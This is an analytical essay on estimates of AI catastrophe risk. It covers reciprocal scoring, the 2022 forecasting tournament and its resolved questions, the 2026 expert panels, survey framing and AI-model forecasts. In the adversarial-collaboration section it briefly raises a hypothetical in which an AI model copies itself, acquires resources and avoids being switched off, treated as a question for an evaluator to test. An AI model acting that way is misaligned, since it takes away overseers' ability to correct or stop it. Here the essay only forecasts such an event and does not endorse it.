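Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 1,284 after dropping those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks ahead, on topics such as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. Everyone was paid $5. The researchers divided the participants into groups with different rules for winning a bonus,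 and five people in each group won a further $100. They also gave the questions to 17 superforecasters, who received $25 each.

| Group | People | Who won the bonuses | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Those closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
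| Superforecasters | 17 | Those closest to the real outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

(Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. The last column also takes in each person's 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentile forecasts.)

On central forecasts, people trying to match the superforecasters did as well as people trying to match the real outcomes, and both groups beat the control group. On the full range, those scored against real outcomes did slightly better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups with an incentive to be accurate typically spent four to seven minutes longer on the survey than the control group, which took 37 minutes.

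This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a panel as to match the facts. It is weaker evidence that the method produces accurate estimates, because the superforecasters in this experiment were close to the right answers. They were forecasting temperatures and oil prices a few weeks ahead, and anyone trying to match them was also trying to match reality. Nobody knows whether a panel on AI catastrophe is accurate.

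The second study was closer to the method's intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks predicting US deaths from COVID, first as things stood and then under 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Besides a participation fee, they earned a bonus that was larger the closer their forecasts were to the other team's median. This study had no control group.

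The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Nobody can check most of their forecasts, because the US never adopted the policies in that form. Later research partly supported the ranking. For example, researchers also concluded that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings would do little, but they found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

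The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median was 280,000 for 2020, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had already died by 29 September.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The COVID result exposes the weakest assumption in the theory, which is that errors are independent. Suppose all the forecasters share a bias b, perhaps because they read the same articles, so that each reports θ + b + εᵢ, where εᵢ is that person's own random error. If the teams are large, the random errors mostly cancel in the other team's median, which is close to θ + b. The penalty is then about

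((θ + b + εᵢ) − (θ + b))² = εᵢ².

The shared bias, b, has dropped out. Larger teams reduce the random errors but not b, and close agreement between teams can't reveal it. For small probabilities, the scoring can even favour a shared underestimate. In the invented example, if everyone on North and South divided their forecasts by ten, every penalty would shrink by a factor of 100.

A forecaster who sees the shared bias has a reason to go along with it. A member of North who believes the risk is 12% but expects South's median to be 4% will report 4% if they care only about the prize, and 8% if they care equally about the prize and the truth. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records are known to be well calibrated, so betting that they are biased is a poor way to win. That argument holds where the records are relevant, but superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitical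 and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. In an anonymous survey after the COVID study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, though usually by a small margin.

Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A forecaster who alone has read an important article should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams help with obscure facts, but a fiftieth member is unlikely to notice a mistaken assumption that nobody else questions.

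*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a design paper written before the tournament, treated reciprocal scores as a silver standard. It advised trusting them only where they had been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes. It also proposed pairing each long-run question with a reciprocal one. The tournament did this by asking participants for their own probability and, separately, for their predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say.

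Participants gave both their own estimates and predictions of other people's answers, so nobody had to distort their own estimate to win. But the reciprocal score depended on the predictions, while the estimates that later became famous were the participants' own. For 2050 and 2100, then, money encouraged people to study the question and understand the other side, but did not directly reward a good estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), an essay on the results, similarly argues that the organisers were mostly asking people with good records for their honest impressions.

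### The AI estimates of 2022

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts as of the tournament's close on 31 October 2022.

| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
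| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 are about six times the superforecasters', and their estimates for extinction are about eight times as high. The ratios for 2030 are much larger, at 35 for a catastrophe and 200 for extinction, but humanity's survival to that date would be little evidence that one group's estimates were better than the other's.

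The groups disagreed most about AI. Experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for superforecasters. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers.

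The wording of a question can greatly change estimates this small. In a separate survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. Readers of the institute's announcement found this alarming, but an employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a wording effect of one order of magnitude would be larger than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction by 2100.

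Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave median estimates of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all the AI experts. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave 1.82% and 0.088%. Someone who trusts reciprocal scoring would therefore lean towards the low estimates.

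There are several reasons to be careful about this. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. People also often assume that others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers the reciprocal scores of people with high estimates, whether or not their estimates are right.

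### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups' estimates closer together, with the experts contributing knowledge and the superforecasters judgement. It did not, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. When the institute questioned a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most gave much the same answers as before.

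Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for views they already held, and did so more freely on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which supports this explanation. But the superforecasters had the same freedom, since a very low forecast for 2100 is no more likely than a high one to embarrass anybody soon.

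Participants described more ordinary obstacles. McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most superforecasters, reported meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, like the hype before earlier disappointments, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why this time might differ. Another participant waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details. A third doubted that comment threads change anyone's mind on such complex subjects and wanted live calls.

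Dropout may also have affected the results. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but for most academics a tournament is an odd way to spend time. The experts who kept going for months may have cared unusually strongly about the outcome, which would make them more worried than their colleagues and harder to persuade.

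### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (the larger total presumably counts each date separately). The institute published its analysis on 2 September 2025. The AI questions produced the biggest surprises, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

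| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
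| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The four results weren't independent, because a forecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was bound to be wrong on all four. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would (the product of the four ratios, 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). Treated as a single fact, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four.

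On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air reached 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

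Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did not beat the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

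The simple rules did well largely because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would give AI catastrophe a probability of zero, but its good record on these questions would be almost no evidence that zero is right.

### Does short-run skill carry over?

The tournament included near-term questions mainly to learn whose long-term estimates deserve more trust. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100, but found no pattern. Correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

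Within this tournament, the more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give lower probabilities of catastrophe, which undermines one common argument for the low estimates. They didn't tend to give higher ones either, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that their 12% is right.

The result also complicates the case for reciprocal scoring. People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but people with high accuracy did not. If reciprocal scores are a good proxy for accuracy, both measures should have had the same relationship to risk estimates. This may be because reciprocal scores partly measured how well people knew superforecasters' opinions.

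With so few questions, though, a correlation near zero can't rule out a modest real one. With 169 people, sampling error alone makes an observed correlation of zero compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck hides more. A person's score on 38 questions reflects both skill and chance, and chance weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

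If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in forecasters' accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on AI risk would appear as 0.15, at the edge of what the tournament could detect. Skill's share could well be low, because questions about rare events that did not happen barely distinguish between forecasters, and related questions partly measure the same thing.

Even a strong correlation between accuracy over three years and opinions about 2100 would have had limited meaning, because nobody can yet check those opinions against what happens. It is also uncertain whether skill at three-year forecasts extends to forecasts decades ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock took seriously the objection that accuracy falls quickly towards chance as the horizon lengthens. They expected the most useful participants to be people who revise their short-range forecasts well,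 rather than people who can see decades ahead.

Underestimating AI progress explains only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

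### Looking for a question that would settle it

The institute next tried to find out what the two sides really disagreed about through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. It involved 22 people, chosen because their views were far apart. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the project in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The concerned group began with a 25% probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.1%. After each participant had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

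Karger rejected the idea that the sides had misunderstood each other, because by the end most participants could follow their opponents' arguments. A more hopeful possibility was that they disagreed about the next few years, since people would then learn by 2030 who was right and still have time to act.

To test this, the organisers asked each participant for the probability of some near-term event, and for their probability of catastrophe if it happened and if it did not. These conditional forecasts can be drawn as a conditional tree, with a branch for each outcome and further branches for later events. A question is good for resolving a dispute if learning the answer would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together.

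One of the strongest candidates was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and said it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The rules of probability then fix the other branch. If x is their estimate when the event does not happen,

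0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x = 0.091%.

The sceptics therefore expected their estimate to end up almost exactly where it had started. If the event did happen, their estimate would still be only 1%. The concerned group's estimate would rise too, so the gap in percentage points might widen.

The best near-term question would have narrowed the initial gap of about 25 percentage points by about one point on average. Karger called this the most disappointing finding because it means that even people who agree in advance on what to watch for will probably still disagree in 2030.

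The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. A very bad outcome meant either extinction or a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Karger also saw signs of a deeper disagreement about how fragile the world is. In the original tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that they did not disagree with the others only about AI.

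The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If Bostrom has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, and if not, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of about 1.09.

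## Estimates published in 2026 by two expert panels and by AI models

Three sets of estimates published in 2026 took people much less time than the tournament, whose participants argued for four months. Two came from surveys of experts, and one came from AI models that answer the same questions every week. The median expert on one panel gives an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by the end of 2030, while the other panel gives each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by roughly the same date. Differences between the questions explain much of this gap, but probably not all of it.

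### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people about AI repeatedly. This helps separate real changes of mind from noise, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and may reveal which experts respond well to new evidence.

The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and they qualify through their standing in those fields. The superforecasters earned that title through accurate forecasts, most of them in earlier tournaments and some on Good Judgment Open, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

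Panellists state their forecasts and write their reasons. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 50 to 100 hours per person in the adversarial collaboration that followed the tournament. The Institute reports each group's median, which gives every member's answer equal weight. It is easy to pay people for 44 minutes of work, but a bonus for accuracy can't do much to improve answers to questions about 2050 or 2100.

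In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked them to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

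| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Anyone who thinks AI is already on the rapid path should take this panel's estimate for 2050 to be 5%, not 2%. (The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 5% by 2050 without assuming rapid progress, according to Hadshar, but LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers.)

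The panellists' written reasons overlapped more than their estimates did. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, and about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. For the period to 2100, the median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those who chose a high share thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

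### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The other panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity is supposed to stop experts from deferring to the most senior panelist. The method is well established in this field, and Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI's future conducted between 2014 and 2024.

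*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three rounds held between September and November 2025. The project, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people in its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, reached others through professional networks and let anyone apply through a public form. The email invitations and nominations reached 826 people, 163 of whom took part, so the remaining 109 or so must have come through the form and the networks.

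The main paper mentions no fee for panellists, but many of them are among its authors, and a publication benefits a researcher whether or not their forecasts prove right. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, affordable precautions. The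 team then averaged the answers.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
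| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

These are the five risks with the highest average severity. Of all 24 risks, 18 had a mean estimate of at least 10% under business as usual, and all 24 stayed above 5% even with precautions. The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

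In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. MIT's web page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less carefully worded. It states that 18 of the risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which suggests that the probabilities were measured.

### Deaths, dollars and democracy

The two panels set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel's can be met with a million deaths or none. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their more lenient definition makes their results difficult to compare with those of forecasting tournaments.

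LEAP also asked about a category closer to Delphi's, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The amount of damage equivalent to one death still differs between the two questions. It can be roughly estimated by dividing each question's financial threshold by its number of deaths. The middle row of this table shows a level of harm from the AI models' dashboard, described below.

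| Question | Deaths | Or damage of | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| AI models' dashboard, one level of harm | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study, catastrophe | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The Delphi study's top category is therefore easier to reach through financial losses, whereas LEAP's event is easier to reach through deaths. Ordinary losses can also cross a financial threshold if they add up for long enough. When the Delphi team tested its scale, a catastrophe began at $10 billion, and the team raised the figure because some AI risks already caused more damage than that every year.

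Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. Interpolating the missing years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for three-fifths of that, it would account for about $100 billion of reported losses in one country. That would qualify as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale if a panellist adds up losses over the five years, but it would not count towards LEAP's 0.3%.

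The median LEAP expert gives the smaller event a 62% chance by the end of 2050. Superforecasters give it 70% and the public 35%. The Institute adds that, if such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters give even odds that it happens by 2035. The next sentence gives a one-in-four chance of "such an event happening by 2031", without repeating the condition, and the difference matters. If the condition still applies, the overall probability for experts is

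0.25 × 62% = 15.5% by 2031, and 0.50 × 62% = 31% by 2035.

If the 25% is unconditional, the experts believe that 40% of the risk to 2050 (25 divided by 62) falls before 2031 and only another 10% in the four years after that. This is possible but odd, because the forecasters expect AI to become more capable. The conditional reading is more natural, since the Institute seems to have asked for the dates by which the event, if it happens at all, has a 25% and a 50% chance of having happened. The unconditional probability by 2031 is therefore probably about 15%. (Multiplying two medians gives only an approximate answer.)

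Even this makes the Delphi panel look more worried. It gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, over a slightly shorter period and with a death threshold 20,000 times higher. Intangible harms and slowly accumulating losses could explain the difference, because LEAP asked about a single event. Some of it could also come from how each panel combined individual answers into one figure.

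### Averages and answer boxes

LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. When most people give a low probability and a few give a very high one, the mean is much larger than the median. In an invented example, nine experts answer 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is 3% and the mean is 12.5%, so a Delphi-style summary would put this risk above 10% although six of the nine experts gave it 5% or less.

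One careless or strategic panellist can raise a mean a lot but can hardly move a median. But a median also ignores how worried the most worried experts are, and they may be right. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe, and the choice between mean and median matters most when experts disagree in this way. They have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

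The answer format probably raised the Delphi figures too. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among categories tend towards equal shares, which is called partition dependence. An expert who had no idea and spread 100 points evenly over the five levels would put 20 on catastrophe, and the highest average in the study was 21.5. The panel clearly didn't answer blindly, since it distinguished between risks and lowered every estimate when it assumed precautions. Still, the 24 risks include AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. It is hard to see how that would lead to a catastrophe within five years, even an intangible one, but an expert with 100 points to distribute could easily leave five on the catastrophe level.

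LEAP's format has its own bias. Panellists type a single probability for the death of a tenth of humanity instead of filling in boxes, and may enter 0.1% or 0.01% with little thought about which. As with the Brier score, they lose nothing noticeable if their estimate is ten times too low.

The panels' questions also differ in whether anyone could settle them. Most of LEAP's questions can be resolved because they specify a number of deaths and a deadline, although someone would have to judge whether AI was the direct cause. Nobody has defined a test for a civilisation-scale loss of privacy, so two experts could agree about everything that happens by 2030 and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

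Strict rules can also exclude events that closely resemble the one being forecast. In the same LEAP survey, experts estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A reader might think the event had more or less happened, but the forecasters knew in advance what would count.

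### Adding up eighteen risks

Eighteen risks of 10% each would seem to make a catastrophe by 2030 nearly certain. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

Using the published means for the five risks in the table and 10% for each of the other 13 raises the result to 91%. Anyone who believed that figure would presumably expect a global disaster within five years.

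Some of the risks must be able to happen together, however, because their probabilities add up to at least 180%. If the same disasters counted under every heading, the chance of at least one risk occurring would equal the chance of the most likely one, which is 21.5%. Without any assumption about how much the risks overlap, the panel's estimates therefore imply a total between 21.5% and 100%.

A simple model shows how quickly a shared cause brings the total down. Suppose there is a 20% chance that efforts to control AI fail badly, and that each of the 18 risks then has an even chance of turning into a catastrophe. Otherwise none of them does. Each risk still has a probability of 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only

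0.20 × (1 − 0.5¹⁸), or just under 20%.

The study's categories overlap a good deal. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps make a biological weapon, which fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competition between developers is also a category, though it is more a cause of disasters than a type of disaster, so an attack made possible by a rushed release might count a third time. The team warns readers not to conclude that the experts expect at least one catastrophe. It did not ask the experts for the combined probability, and it thinks the outcomes are probably correlated.

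The 18 averages may not represent any combined belief, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the averages come from 18 different, overlapping groups. Asking every panellist one more question, the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030, would have been more useful for comparison with LEAP than all the other questions.

Even the lowest possible total, 21.5%, is higher than the roughly 15% that LEAP's experts appear to give to the smaller event. Selection may partly explain this. Most of the Delphi experts work on AI risk or governance, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for such surveys are more worried than their peers. The researchers also acknowledge that the panellists are not forecasters with a record of accuracy and may be less well calibrated than such forecasters.

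### Testing the experts first

Risk analysts in other fields can test how well calibrated their experts are. In Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions from their own subject. They don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below them 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

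These three values create four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares of true answers that fall in each range should be close to

p = (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%).

If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually do, and there are N questions, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

D is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck. Take two experts who answer 20 questions each. (These figures are invented too.)

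| Expert | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

Expert B is badly overconfident, because half of the true answers fall outside a range that should contain nine in ten. Calibration alone would reward an expert for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also measures how informative the ranges are, I, which is higher when they are narrow. Each expert's weight in the final estimate is then

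weight = C × I if C is above a chosen cutoff, and zero otherwise.

A cutoff of 0.05 would exclude Expert B's answers from the combined forecast. The rule also gives experts a reason to be honest, because over many questions they get the greatest expected weight by stating the values they believe, much as under a proper scoring rule.

Neither 2026 panel weights its experts by their accuracy on test questions. The Delphi study's methods include no such questions, and every expert who rated a risk counts equally towards its average. LEAP's medians also treat panellists equally, but LEAP is collecting forecasts that could be used for similar weighting. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the panel's eighth survey, includes a question about the longest software tasks that an AI model will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured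 by how long they take a human expert. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. After a few dozen questions like this, the Institute could weight its experts by their accuracy.

This may not change the estimate for 2050 by much. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. If that is also true of LEAP's experts, a weighted estimate will be close to the unweighted one. Cooke's method also works best when the test questions resemble the question of interest, and there are no past AI catastrophes to write test questions about.

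### What researchers answer when the wording changes

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people than either panel, but most respondents have no track record of accuracy and no chance to revise their answers. Small changes in wording can then have a large effect. Sarma and colleagues list framing among the main weaknesses of such surveys, along with selection and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

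The best-known series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts. In its 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The respondents presumably pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

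Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents to the same survey gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Critics objected that this framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. The wording also combines extinction with survival under permanent disempowerment, so the 5% is not an estimate of either outcome alone. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

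The same answers equally support a hopeful summary, since about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", without asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK titled its account of the survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But a person who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud or surveillance, which they see every day. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so their answers don't show how likely they would say extinction is if asked directly. The London team valued the answers as evidence of researchers' present concerns, not as predictions.

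*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result can't be converted into a probability either. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% might support a pause because a delay seems to do little harm, while another who puts it at 20% might oppose one because they expect less careful developers to continue.

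LEAP's first report said that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who is almost sure that 30% of the panel will choose it should answer 30%, even if they think the scenario itself is very unlikely. The Institute corrected its description after readers pointed this out.

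### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of probability estimates made by AI models. Each week, every model searches the web itself, reads what it finds, and submits its forecasts with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The dashboard reports the median of four models, weighted equally. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

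AIRO's questions are close enough to LEAP's to compare directly. Both concern the death of about a tenth of the world's population.

| Source | AI, by 2030 | AI, by 2050 | Any cause, by 2050 | AI, by 2100 | Any cause, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, median of four models | 0.47% | 6% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 19% |
| LEAP, median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 4.2% | 5% | 10% |

The models' and experts' estimates seem to be similar for dangers that don't involve AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, though this comparison is rough because medians don't subtract exactly. The difference is in their estimates of the danger from AI, and it is much wider for 2050 than for 2030.

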